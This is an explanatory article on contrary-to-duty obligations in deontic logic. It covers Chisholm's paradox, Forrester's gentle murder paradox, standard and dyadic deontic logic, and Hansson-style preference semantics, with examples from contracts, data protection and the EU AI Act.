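# Contrary-to-duty obligations and dyadic deontic logic

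## Duties that apply once another duty is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only when someone has broken another duty. For example, if you break a promise you ought to have kept, you ought to apologise. The term belongs to deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with obligation, permission and prohibition. Such duties are common in morality and law and easy to understand, but they are hard to express in a formal language. In the best-known deontic logic, a set of four sentences describing such a case comes out contradictory, even though the sentences seem consistent. This is Chisholm's paradox, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, and much of the work in the field since then has consisted of attempts to resolve it.

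In the promise example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, you promise a friend on Monday to help her on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. Helping her on Friday is the primary obligation, meaning the duty whose breach brings another duty into force. The duty to apologise on Saturday if you did not turn up is the contrary-to-duty obligation. You also have a duty not to apologise if you did turn up, since you would have nothing to apologise for. A conditional duty like this, whose condition is that you keep the primary obligation, is called an according-to-duty obligation, or "compatible-with-duty" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). The duty to apologise is contrary-to-duty because its condition holds only if you have done something you ought not to have done, not because of the act of apologising itself.

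Data protection law has the same structure. Organisations must process personal data lawfully, for instance with the person's consent. If they have processed it unlawfully, Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires them to erase it without undue delay. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) adds an according-to-duty obligation from outside the regulation: a company's agreement with a customer may require it to keep the data, provided that it processes the data lawfully.

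Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, searched the Act for duties of this type. High-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 20, a provider who has reason to consider that its system on the market does not meet them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Lawniczak writes the according-to-duty counterpart as "if the system complies, the provider must not take corrective action", but adds in a footnote that "need not" may be the better reading. It surely is, because nobody would penalise a company for withdrawing a compliant product. A contrary-to-duty obligation therefore does not always have an opposite duty that applies when the first duty is met.

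Under the Act, the party that breaks the primary obligation need not be the one that acquires the new duty. Article 36 concerns notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether AI systems conform. If a notified body fails in its obligations, the public authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. Other duties look contrary-to-duty but may not be. For example, the authority must investigate a body that "no longer meets" the requirements for designation. Lawniczak points out that, on a strict reading, the body had to satisfy those requirements only before its designation. If so, a body that later falls short of them breaks no obligation, and the duty to investigate is an ordinary conditional duty.

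A code needs duties that apply after a breach because most people neglect their primary duties from time to time, and what they do next still matters (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Contracts contain many such duties. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) mentions duties to give notice of a delay, to compensate, to replace defective goods and to pay penalties. Without them, a contract would give the parties no guidance when they started to disagree.

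Computer systems also need contrary-to-duty rules. McNamara and Prakken, in their *Introduction* to the field, observe that designers would ideally enforce good behaviour outright, but that implementations deviate from their specifications and outside causes produce errors. A specification for a fault-tolerant system therefore has to include the corrective actions for when the system fails. One of their examples is a library database with the constraint that borrowers return books within three weeks. If the database rejected every record that broke this constraint, the librarian could never enter an overdue book, let alone charge for it. A contrary-to-duty rule is unnecessary where a designer can make a breach impossible, for example by locking a file against unauthorised users.

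### Standard deontic logic

The logic starts from propositions, which are statements that are either true or false. The negation of A is written ¬A. The material conditional A → B is a minimal version of "if A, then B". It is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case, so it is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. For example, "you break your promise → it snows in July" is true if you keep your promise. Mathematicians accept this, but it causes problems for anyone trying to express duties that depend on a breach, because as long as nobody commits the breach, every material conditional with the breach as its antecedent is true.

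A possible world is a complete way things could be, with each proposition either true or false in it. Standard deontic logic, or SDL, grew out of a 1951 system by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Its semantics assigns to each world a set of ideal worlds, in which everything is as it should be by the norms of the world one starts from. There is always at least one. The operator O is then easy to define:

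- OA ("A is obligatory") is true when A holds in all the ideal worlds.
- PA ("A is permitted") abbreviates ¬O¬A, so A holds in at least one ideal world.
- FA ("A is forbidden") abbreviates O¬A, so A holds in none of them.

Nothing here makes the actual world ideal. OA can be true while A is false, and that combination is how SDL represents a violation.

The first of three SDL principles that matter for what follows is K, which distributes obligation over the conditional: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). Suppose it ought to be that if the manager reviews the budget, she submits it for approval, and suppose she ought to review it. Then she ought to submit it. K holds because if a conditional and its antecedent are both true in every ideal world, the consequent is too.

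The principle D rules out conflicting duties: OA → ¬O¬A. If A is obligatory, its negation is not. D holds because there is at least one ideal world, and no world contains both A and ¬A. People who draft codes sometimes aim for this property on purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude AI models to behave, includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic notes that Claude should always be able to comply with all of them at once, because refusing to act never breaks any. Refusal plays the part of the guaranteed ideal world. (The company grants that refusing can still go against its other priorities for the model.)

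Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas object to D, but if it is dropped from SDL, a single conflict between duties makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. If OA and O¬A are both true, A and ¬A must both hold in every ideal world, so there can be no ideal worlds. Every proposition and its negation then trivially hold in all ideal worlds.

RM closes obligation under logical consequence: if B follows logically from A, then OB follows from OA. The proof takes three lines.

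1. Suppose A → B is a theorem, so that it holds in every world.
2. It then holds in every ideal world, which gives O(A → B). (SDL has a rule for this step: whatever is a theorem is obligatory.)
3. By K, OA → OB.

RM, the rule that whatever follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory, has odd instances. For example, "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail the letter or burn it", which nobody would give as advice. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, nonetheless want to keep at least a restricted form of the rule. They argue that someone with a duty not to kill must be able to infer a duty not to kill by strangling. This seems right to me for codes of conduct, since no legislator could list every method of killing.

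SDL sorts worlds into only two classes, ideal and non-ideal, and this is its most important limitation for contrary-to-duty obligations. Calegari and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary town that forbids dogs, requires a fence around any house that has a dog, and forbids fences around houses without one. Every ideal world has no dogs and hence no fences, so SDL cannot represent a duty to put up a fence. But a dog behind a fence is better than a dog on the loose, even though neither situation is ideal, so a logic needs to distinguish degrees of imperfection to express the rule requiring fences.

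*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) ranks violations by giving each norm a positive weight and adding up the weights of the norms an agent violates. If the ban on dogs has a weight of 5 and the fence rule has a weight of 1, the total is 5 for a fenced dog and 6 for an unfenced dog. Any positive weights would produce the same order, because breaking both duties always adds to the total for breaking the primary one alone. SDL puts both cases in the same class.

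### Violations and exceptions

It is tempting to think that a contrary-to-duty obligation replaces the duty it follows, much as a special rule replaces a general one. Prakken and Sergot show what is wrong with this using the regulations for a holiday cottage:

1. No cottage may have a fence.
2. If a cottage does have a fence, the fence has to be white.
3. Cottages by the sea are free to have one.

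An exception stops a duty from applying, but a violation does not. The owner of a fenced cottage by the sea owes nothing, because rule 3 exempts the cottage from rule 1. The owner of an inland cottage with a white fence obeys rule 2 but still violates rule 1, and must pay any fine for that violation. If the inland fence is brown, the owner breaks both rules.

Some logicians had proposed handling contrary-to-duty rules with non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Given that there is a fence, such a system derives the duty to make it white (rule 2) and blocks the duty to have none (rule 1). This avoids the contradiction but also removes the grounds for a fine, because the inland owner with the white fence then counts as having broken no rule, just like the owner by the sea. Prakken and Sergot reject the approach for this reason, and the objection looks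 decisive against any system that lets rule 2 defeat rule 1.

Contrary-to-duty obligations and exceptions can have the same grammatical form. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) contains both "one ought not kill; if one kills someone, she ought to kill her gently" and a rule against killing the dog Fido, paired with a duty to kill him if he is attacking a child. Both pairs combine a prohibition with a conditional duty, but they differ in whether the condition can come true without anyone breaking the prohibition. Fido can attack a child before anybody has killed anything, so the duty to kill him is an exception. Nobody can kill someone without breaking the rule against killing, so the duty to kill gently is contrary-to-duty. Under the cottage regulations, there can be a fence by the sea without any breach, so rule 2 is contrary-to-duty only inland. The three rules leave unclear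 whether a seaside fence has to be white.

Whether an action was permitted or only excused affects more than fines. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) gives the example of a privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses an illegal collector who destroys the information before accessing it. The act also grants a further permission to anyone who is permitted to collect the information. An organisation with a court order gets this further permission, but one that collected the information illegally and then destroyed it does not, because its collection was never permitted.

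A single case can involve both a violation and an exception. Under Article 17 of the data protection regulation, the duty to erase does not apply to the extent that an organisation needs the data for legal claims. An organisation that processed a file unlawfully and now needs it in court may keep it for that purpose. The exception removes the duty to erase, but the unlawful processing is still a violation.

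SDL's one-place operator has no slot for a duty's condition, so logicians added a two-place, or dyadic, operator. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, write O(B/A) for "it ought to be the case that B given A", where B is the content of the duty and A is its condition. The notation imitates that of conditional probability, and logicians usually interpret it by ranking worlds from better to worse. In this notation, the second cottage rule becomes O(the fence is white/there is a fence), and the duty to apologise becomes O(you apologise/you break your promise). Some authors, including Calegari and colleagues, put the condition first.

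## Chisholm's paradox and its variants

Chisholm made his case against the one-place operator in a four-page article in the journal *Analysis* in December 1963, as Ostalé (2014) records. His example is about a man, whom later authors call Jones, and some neighbours who need his help:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
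3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 1 is the primary obligation, sentence 2 is an according-to-duty obligation and sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The rules are sensible because neighbours who wrongly believe that help is on its way may stop looking for it elsewhere. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses consistency and independence to test translations into logic.

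Let h mean "he goes to help" and t mean "he tells them he is coming". The most literal translation into SDL is Oh, O(h → t), ¬h → O¬t and ¬h. In the second formula O stands in front of the whole conditional, because the English begins "it ought to be that if". In the third it stands inside, because the English puts "ought" after the "if" clause. A contradiction follows in a few lines:

1. Oh (sentence 1)
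2. O(h → t) (sentence 2)
3. ¬h → O¬t (sentence 3)
4. ¬h (sentence 4)
5. Oh → Ot (from 2, by K)
6. Ot (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬t (from 6, by D)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Jones goes in every ideal world, and in every ideal world where he goes, he tells his neighbours he is coming, so he tells them in every ideal world. Line 7 requires that he tells them in none, which is impossible as long as there is an ideal world. The duty in line 6 comes from another duty (deontic detachment), while the duty in line 7 comes from a fact (factual detachment). McNamara and Prakken trace the paradox to the clash between these two kinds of detachment.

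The result is even stranger without sentence 4. Sentences 1 and 2 still imply ¬O¬t, which together with ¬h → O¬t implies h. So three rules about what Jones ought to do prove that he does it. If this translation were right, a legislature could guarantee obedience to a law by adding two suitable conditional rules.

### Other translations

The obvious suspicion is that the fault lies in translating sentences 2 and 3 differently. There are two places to put O in each, which gives four combinations:

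| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Problem | Duties about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | contradiction | Ot and O¬t |
| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 | O¬t |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 | Ot |
| h → Ot | O(¬h → ¬t) | both of these | none |

In the second row, h → Ot is true because Jones does not go, and "if Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down" is true for the same reason. But nobody would infer sentence 2 just from the fact that Jones stays at home.

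In the third row, O(¬h → ¬t) follows from Oh, because h holds in every ideal world and so ¬h → ¬t does too. But O(¬h → t) follows for the same reason, so the formula cannot express the point of sentence 3, which is that if Jones stays at home, silence is better than a false announcement. This row also implies that a Jones who is not going has a duty to tell his neighbours that he is, which is the opposite of what sentence 3 requires.

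Logicians knew about part of this problem before Chisholm. In 1951 von Wright used O(A → B) to express that doing A commits you to B. Arthur Prior objected in 1954 that any forbidden act would then commit you to everything. Chisholm's third sentence fails in the third row for the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone now agrees that a one-place operator and a material conditional cannot express that sentence. Logicians still dispute whether to replace the operator with a two-place one or to keep it and find a better conditional.

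### Three quick replies

Someone who wants to keep the literal translation could drop D. The four formulas are then consistent, because Ot and O¬t can both hold. But Chisholm's story does not sound like a moral dilemma. Jones has done wrong by staying at home, but few people would say that he will also break a duty about the phone call whatever he does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that both duties remain, and SDL without D then makes everything else obligatory too.

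The second problem has a technical remedy. In *A Paraconsistentist Approach to Chisholm's Paradox*, Coniglio and Peron develop logics in which contradictory obligations do not make everything obligatory, and some of these logics tolerate such conflicts. But merely tolerating conflicts does not solve the first problem, that the four sentences do not seem to imply a conflict.

Another option is to give up closure under consequence, the rule RM. This is not enough by itself for Chisholm's set, because line 5 uses K rather than RM. Dropping K as well blocks the step to Ot and leaves Jones with a duty not to tell them, which is the right answer if he stays at home. But if he does go, then without K it does not follow that he ought to tell them, even though he ought to go and it ought to be that if he goes he tells them.

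The last quick reply is to deny the intuitions. If Chisholm's sentences are inconsistent, or one of them is redundant, SDL has made no mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that there is no independent reason to distrust the intuitions, and that showing some such sets to be inconsistent would not help, since a single consistent set is enough to cause the problem. Real codes make the reply even less attractive. The data protection rules, for example, have exactly Chisholm's form, so a defender of the reply would have to hold that they become contradictory as soon as a company processes data unlawfully, which is just when the duty to erase is supposed to apply.

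### The gentle murder

In 1984 James William Forrester published a shorter paradox that does not need an according-to-duty obligation. It has three premises. Smith ought not to murder Jones. If he does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently. He does murder Jones. Let m mean "Smith murders Jones" and g mean "Smith murders Jones gently".

1. O¬m (the primary obligation)
2. m → Og (the contrary-to-duty obligation)
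3. m (the fact)
4. Og (from 2 and 3)
5. g → m (murdering someone gently is murdering him)
6. Og → Om (from 5, by RM)
7. Om (from 4 and 6)
8. ¬O¬m (from 7, by D)

Line 8 contradicts line 1, but line 7 is already a problem because it gives Smith a duty to murder Jones. Deriving line 6 requires line 5 to be a truth of logic and not just a fact about Smith. SDL cannot represent adverbs, so the derivation has to add line 5 as an extra theorem, but hardly anyone would question it.

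Forrester took a slightly different route to line 2. According to Joaquin's *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023), he started from O(m → g) and derived m → Og using the principle O(A → B) → (A → OB). Joaquin lists this among the standard principles of deontic logic, but it is not valid in SDL. Adding it would make everything obligatory whenever a duty is broken, which contradicts D. Suppose OA and ¬A are both true. A holds in every ideal world, so O(¬A → B) is true for any B, and the added principle then gives OB. The version that starts from m → Og does not need the principle, so it is the more serious threat.

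Forrester's paradox descends from Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958. Suppose you ought to help a man whom thieves have robbed. Your helping him implies that thieves robbed him, so by RM it ought to be that thieves robbed him. The usual answer is that the scope of "ought" includes only the helping, so the original sentence means that thieves robbed this man and it ought to be that you help him.

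*A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder* (Sinnott-Armstrong 1985) gave the same answer to Forrester. On this reading, the duty in line 4 covers only the gentleness. Some act of Smith's is a murder, and it ought to be that this act is gentle. Being gentle does not imply being a murder, so RM does not apply and the derivation stops at line 6.

This works well for "gently" only because an act can be gentle without being a murder. Suppose the second rule says that if Smith kills Jones, he ought to behead him rather than strangle him slowly. On the scope reading, the act ought to be a beheading. Every beheading is a killing, so RM implies that the act ought to be a killing, and the problem returns. A defender could say that the real duty is to make the death quick, and that beheading is only a means to that. That may be right for this example, but the defender has then rewritten the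 rule to save the logic. Lou Goble criticised the scope reply in 1991 and argued for rejecting RM instead.

Rejecting RM blocks step 6 and removes the formal contradiction, but Smith still has a duty not to murder Jones and a duty to murder him gently, and he cannot fulfil both. D does not rule out this conflict, because it excludes only pairs of the form OA and O¬A.

Joaquin agrees with Forrester that the usual scope reply fails, and proposes that "ought", when it concerns what people should do, applies to commands, not statements. Line 5 is a statement of fact, and nothing about what Smith is obliged to do follows from it. But Joaquin accepts that commands can imply other commands, as "go and clean your room" implies "clean your room". By the same standard, "murder Jones gently" seems to imply "murder Jones", in which case the argument does not need the statement of fact.

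### Variants built against particular solutions

Many proposed solutions work well for one example, and critics have responded by changing the example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that different versions of the paradox may need different solutions, but says that handling them all counts strongly in a proposal's favour.

Critics first changed the timing. In the promise example, you break your promise on Friday and apologise on Saturday. In a logic with dates, the duty not to apologise on Saturday can hold on Monday, and the duty to apologise can hold once Friday has passed, so the two duties never hold at the same time. Chisholm's own example does not fit this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* points out that Jones would most likely telephone before he set out, from a phone fixed to the house, when he can still go. He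 may have decided not to, but McNamara and Prakken note that a decision does not make going impossible, so dating the duties does not separate them.

The same encyclopedia repeats an example from Prakken and Sergot in which the breach and the repair are simultaneous, as are the duties. There ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood. It ought to be that if there are no dogs, there are no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs, and there are dogs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes a version of these rules with a single dog in a logic that has both times and a two-place operator. Even with the same date on every clause, it derives a contradiction, because the dog's presence is already settled.

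The dog rules also do not mention anyone's actions, which makes them hard to handle for another group of solutions that rely on actions. Héctor-Neri Castañeda and others proposed distinguishing the actions a duty requires from the circumstances in which it applies. On Castañeda's version, a duty not to tell follows from the circumstance that Jones stays at home, but no duty to tell follows from his duty to go, where going is treated as an action.

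Daniel Rönnedal gave this example in 2018. You are about to get into your car. The doors ought to be shut once you are inside, and if they are not, a warning light ought to come on as soon as possible afterwards. It ought to be that if the doors are shut, the light stays off. The doors are open. The third "ought" seems to be true, but apparently it does not require anyone to do anything. Because the light comes on after the breach, a logic with dates can treat this case like the broken promise, so the example causes trouble only for solutions based on action.

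The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two defences. One is that a hidden agent, such as the car or its warning system, ought to switch on the light. The other is that an "ought" with no agent is meaningless. The encyclopedia presents both as doubtful, and it is unclear whether a car can have obligations. The manufacturer is also a doubtful candidate for the hidden agent, because its duty was to build a car with a working light. If the bulb has since burnt out, the manufacturer may have done everything it ought to have done, yet the light still ought to be on.

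Another family of solutions distinguishes what ought ideally to be the case from what ought to be done as things actually are. Ideally, Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, but as things are he ought not to. Forrester's example is a problem both for these solutions and for those that assign times to obligations. Smith murders Jones and does so gently at the same moment, so the obligations can't be separated by time. McNamara and Prakken also find it hard to believe that the duty not to kill is merely an ideal, since it seems to apply to Smith in full the whole time.

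A further way to put pressure on this distinction is to add levels. Suppose a library's rules say that borrowers ought to return books on time. Late borrowers ought to pay a fine, in which case they ought to keep their library card, but if they do not pay they ought to hand it in. Now suppose that a logician handles the first breach by using two operators, O₁ for what ought ideally to happen and O₂ for what ought to happen after a breach. A borrower is late and does not pay:

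1. O₂(she pays), because she is late.
2. O₂(if she pays, she keeps her card), because she is late.
3. O₂(she keeps her card), from 1 and 2 by K.
4. O₂(she does not keep her card), because she is late and has not paid.

Chisholm's contradiction recurs within the second operator, with the fine as the primary obligation. A third operator would resolve it, but the contradiction would return if someone added a rule for borrowers who refuse to hand in their cards. Two kinds of "ought" are therefore not enough without an account of how a duty changes as breaches accumulate.

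### Requirements for a solution

In 2002 the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones set out what an adequate solution should achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine requirements. They are not a neutral standard, since Carmo and Jones were arguing for a logic of their own that meets all nine, but most of them correspond to a failure described above. In terms of Chisholm's example:

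1. The translations of the four sentences are consistent.
2. They are logically independent, so none of them follows from the others.
3. The solution also works for examples that seem to involve no time or no action, such as the dogs and the warning signs.
4. The two conditional sentences, 2 and 3, have the same kind of logical form. This rules out the literal translation even apart from the contradiction. It is also one of the more debatable requirements, since Chisholm worded the two sentences differently.
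5. The logic can derive actual obligations, which say what Jones ought to do as things are. He is not going, so he ought not to say that he is.
6. It can derive ideal obligations as well: ideally, Jones goes and tells them he is coming.
7. It can express that someone has violated an obligation. A solution that cancels the duty to help once Jones stays at home fails here.
8. It avoids the pragmatic oddity, the conclusion that Jones ought both to go and to refrain from telling them he is coming.
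9. The logical form of each sentence does not depend on the form of the others. Whether a rule is contrary-to-duty depends on what else is in the code, so without this requirement the passing of a new rule could change the correct translation of an old one.

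## Ranking possible worlds from better to worse

Sven Danielsson in 1968 and Bengt Hansson in 1969 replaced SDL's two classes of worlds with a ranking from better to worse. Under this ranking, O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds (Parent 2021, *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*).

David Lewis's *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (2000), which reprints his 1974 article on these logics, illustrates the idea with a robbery. It ought not to be that you are robbed, so it also ought not to be that you are robbed and then helped. But if you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and in the best of the remaining ones you are helped.

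A preference model has three parts:

- W is a non-empty set of possible worlds.
- ≥ is the betterness relation. If a and b are worlds, a ≥ b means that a is at least as good as b.
- v is a valuation, which assigns to each basic proposition the set of worlds where it is true.

World a is strictly better than b if a ≥ b but not b ≥ a. The two are equally good if both a ≥ b and b ≥ a, and incomparable if neither holds. Let best(A) be the set of best worlds among those where A is true. The truth conditions are:

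- O(B/A) is true if B is true in every world in best(A).
- P(B/A), "B is permitted given A", is true if B is true in at least one world in best(A).

The one-place OB is short for O(B/⊤), where ⊤ is any statement that is true in every world, such as "he goes or he does not". So OB means that B holds in the best worlds of all, which correspond to SDL's ideal worlds.

Whether B is obligatory given A depends only on the best A-worlds. Prakken and Sergot mention a stricter rule, which requires every A-world with B to be better than every A-world without B, and dismiss it as much too strong. Under that rule, you would have no duty to keep a promise if even one world in which you kept it were worse than one in which you broke it, for example because you ran over a pedestrian on the way.

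### Chisholm's set in four worlds

Chisholm's example needs four worlds, one for each combination of going and telling. Parent puts the world where Jones goes and tells his neighbours at the top, the world where he tells them but stays at home at the bottom, and the other two in between. With 1 as the best rank:

| World | Does he go? | Does he tell them? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, t | yes | yes | 1 |
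| h, ¬t | yes | no | 2 |
| ¬h, ¬t | no | no | 2 |
| ¬h, t | no | yes | 3 |

Chisholm's sentences become Oh, O(t/h), O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h.

1. Oh is true because he goes in the best of the four worlds.
2. O(t/h) is true because, of the two worlds where he goes, the better one is the one where he tells them.
3. O(¬t/¬h) is true because, of the two worlds where he stays at home, the better one is the one where he says nothing.
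4. ¬h is true in the two worlds where he stays at home.

All four sentences are therefore true in either of the worlds where Jones stays at home, so they are consistent. They are also independent, since any one of them can be false while the rest are true. Swapping the ranks of the two stay-at-home worlds makes only O(¬t/¬h) false. Raising (h, ¬t) to rank 1 makes only O(t/h) false, and putting (¬h, ¬t) above everything else makes only Oh false. If Jones goes, only ¬h is false.

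SDL produced a contradiction between Ot and O¬t. Here Ot is true because he tells them in the best world of all, and O(¬t/¬h) is also true. The two don't conflict because they concern the best worlds in different sets. Deriving O¬t from O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h would require factual detachment, which is invalid in this model.

The ranking also avoids the two kinds of redundancy in the SDL translations. O(t/¬h) is false even though staying at home is forbidden, so a forbidden act does not commit Jones to everything. O(¬t/h) is false even in worlds where he stays at home, so a conditional duty does not become true just because its condition is false.

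### Strengthening the antecedent

In the four-world model, Ot is true and O(t/¬h) is false. The duty to tell disappears when ¬h is added as a condition, so O(B/A) does not in general imply O(B/A and C).

This inference must fail for any duty that someone can break. Applied to Oh, it would yield O(h/¬h), which means that in the best worlds where Jones stays at home, he goes. That is true only if there are no worlds where he stays at home. In SDL, the inference is valid for duties of the form O(A → B), because A → B implies (A and C) → B, and obligation is closed under consequence.

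Van Fraassen (1972), in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, rejects strengthening because of a case by Lawrence Powers. John and Suzy Mae have broken a primary obligation, and given that wrong, John ought to marry her. But he has also shot her, so given both wrongs he cannot.

Van Fraassen found that an axiom von Wright had suggested for conditional obligations leads to strengthening. The axiom implies that a duty under the condition "C or D" is a duty under C and also a duty under D. Since C is equivalent to "C and B, or C and not B", a duty under C would then also be a duty under "C and not B", whatever B is. The axiom itself fails in the four-world model, where Jones ought to tell them given that he goes or stays at home, but not given that he stays at home.

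Van Fraassen also gives the example that people should answer questions truthfully, but not if the truth would help a crime succeed. This looks like an exception to the duty rather than a violation of it, so some logicians, including Loewer and Belzer, have read these systems as logics of duties that allow exceptions. Prakken and Sergot think this is a mistake, and their cottage rules give a good reason to agree with them.

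A limited form of strengthening still holds. If betterness is transitive and any two worlds are comparable, then P(C/A) and O(B/A) imply O(B/A and C). This is because the best worlds where A and C both hold are then those among the best A-worlds where C holds, and B is true in all of them. Parent glosses the principle as saying that doing what is permitted has no effect on our other obligations.

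If those rules permitted a cottage to be by the sea, the limited principle would extend the ban on fences to seaside cottages, which are supposed to be exempt. The ranking therefore has the unintended implication that cottages ought not to be by the sea. The drafter can avoid this by restricting the ban to inland cottages, but that means writing the exception into the rule because the logic does not handle it.

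### Hansson's three systems

Hansson called his systems "dyadic standard systems of deontic logic", or DSDL. He gave truth conditions but no axioms, and his language was narrow. As Parent, in *Maximality vs. Optimality in Dyadic Deontic Logic*, describes it, no formula could place one obligation inside another or combine a duty with a plain fact. Hansson therefore had no single formula for "Jones ought to go and he does not". Lennart Åqvist later lifted both restrictions. The systems differ in what they require of betterness:

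- DSDL1 requires only reflexivity, meaning that every world is at least as good as itself.
- DSDL2 adds the limit assumption: if there are any A-worlds, there is a best one.
- DSDL3 adds transitivity (if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c) and totalness (for any two worlds, at least one is at least as good as the other).

DSDL1 allows betterness to be circular. Suppose a committee ranks three worlds by majority vote. From best to worst, one member ranks them a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. The majority then ranks a above b, b above c and c above a, so no world is best. "Every best world is a B-world" is trivially true when there are no best worlds, which makes everything obligatory. Parent reports a 2009 proposal to count one world as at least as good as another if a chain of comparisons leads from the first to the second. All three worlds in the circle would then be best.

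The limit assumption in DSDL2 excludes such circles. It also guarantees that if A is possible, whatever is obligatory given A is permitted given A. According to Parent, this seems to have been Hansson's main reason for the assumption.

DSDL2 does not require the ranking to be transitive. In *A complete axiom set for Hansson's deontic logic DSDL2*, Parent (2009) notes that a number of moral philosophers and decision theorists have criticised transitivity. One common reason is that small differences can add up. Suppose a debtor can pay at noon, at half past twelve or at one o'clock. Half an hour makes no difference, so paying at half past is as good as paying at noon, and paying at one is as good as paying at half past. But an hour does make a difference, so paying at noon is better than paying at one.

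The best worlds are the ones where he pays at noon or at half past, so he ought to pay by half past but need not pay at noon. But given that he does not pay at noon, the best worlds are those where he pays at half past or at one, so he no longer has a duty to pay by half past. DSDL2 allows this model, but DSDL3 rules it out because it requires the ranking to be transitive. Anyone writing a code of rules with deadlines has good reason to want transitivity, even if they doubt that value is transitive in general.

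### Worlds that cannot be compared

If some worlds are incomparable, "best" can mean two things. A world is optimal in a set if it is at least as good as every world in the set. It is maximal if no world in the set is strictly better. Every optimal world is maximal, but a maximal world need not be optimal.

Suppose you have promised to spend the same evening with Ann and with Ben, who live in different cities. You visit Ann in one world and Ben in the other, and neither world is at least as good as the other. Both worlds are maximal, because no world is better than either of them, but they are not optimal, because an optimal world must be at least as good as every other.

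A third world, where you visit nobody, is worse than both of these. If "best" means maximal, you ought to make one of the two visits. If it means optimal, there are no best worlds, so everything is obligatory, including staying at home. Defining obligation by optimal worlds therefore requires a form of the limit assumption that rules out this example.

Hansson used maximal worlds (those that no world is better than), as did Prakken and Sergot, while Spohn and Åqvist used optimal worlds (those at least as good as every world). The choice makes no difference in DSDL3, because all worlds are comparable and so every maximal world is also optimal. Parent proved that even without this comparability, called totalness, the two readings often produce the same logic if each is paired with its own version of the limit assumption.

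One exception concerns the limited form of strengthening. Parent gives a three-world model in which it fails for maximal worlds, even though betterness is transitive. The following story fits the model. You can take the early bus to Ann and arrive on time, take the late bus to Ann and arrive late, or take the late bus to Ben, who expects you later, and arrive on time. Reaching Ann on time is better than reaching her late, but visiting Ben is not comparable with either. The maximal worlds are those where you reach Ann on time or visit Ben, so you ought to be on time, and the late bus is permitted. But among the late-bus worlds, reaching Ann late is also maximal, so the duty to be on time no longer holds given that you take the late bus.

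Critics of Hansson objected that people cannot compare every pair of worlds. Spohn (1975), in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, defended him by arguing that DSDL3 does not need every pair to be comparable. Parent replies that Spohn could say so only because he used optimal worlds, since the limit assumption then already makes worlds comparable. If a condition is true in just two worlds, one of them has to be optimal, so it must be at least as good as the other. If there are finitely many basic propositions, and no two worlds agree on all of them, the same argument covers every pair. Spohn's defence therefore drops comparability as a separate assumption, but the limit assumption still implies it.

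### When there is no best world

Suppose you break a promise at noon and ought to apologise, the sooner the better. However soon after noon you apologise, you could have done it sooner. So for every world where you broke the promise there is a better one, and none is best. On Hansson's truth condition, everything is then obligatory given the breach, including never apologising.

The limit assumption excludes this model. Lewis objected that infinite sequences of better and better worlds are a serious possibility, and he preferred to change the truth condition. Danielsson and van Fraassen proposed essentially the same change:

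O(B/A) is true if there is a world where A and B both hold, and B also holds in every A-world at least as good as that one.

For B to be obligatory given A, there must be a point in the ranking at or above which all the A-worlds are B-worlds. For example, given the breach, you ought to apologise within a minute and have no duty to stay silent. This is because there is a world with the breach where you apologise after thirty seconds, and you apologise at least as quickly in every such world that is at least as good.

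By the same reasoning, you ought to apologise within ten seconds, within one second, and within any other interval, however short. You can fulfil any one of these duties but not all of them together. Lewis accepted this consequence. He wrote that the limit assumption guarantees that the full story of how things ought to be "is a possible story", and that without it there may be no such story. Everyone who apologises then breaks infinitely many duties, which is uncomfortable but better than a duty not to apologise. It also fits the thought that you could always have been a little quicker.

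The two conditions also differ when A is impossible, such as 0 = 1. Hansson's condition makes O(B/A) true for every B, while the one used by Lewis and van Fraassen makes it false for every B. Lewis thought the choice mattered little because each operator can be defined from the other, and he found it baffling to ask what ought to be the case given an impossibility.

The limit assumption does not affect which formulas are valid under the new condition, as Loewer and Belzer also observe. Lewis proved this by showing that any formula that fails in some model fails in one with finitely many worlds, and a finite ranking cannot go up forever. The assumption makes a difference only when there are infinitely many duties at once, as in the apology example.

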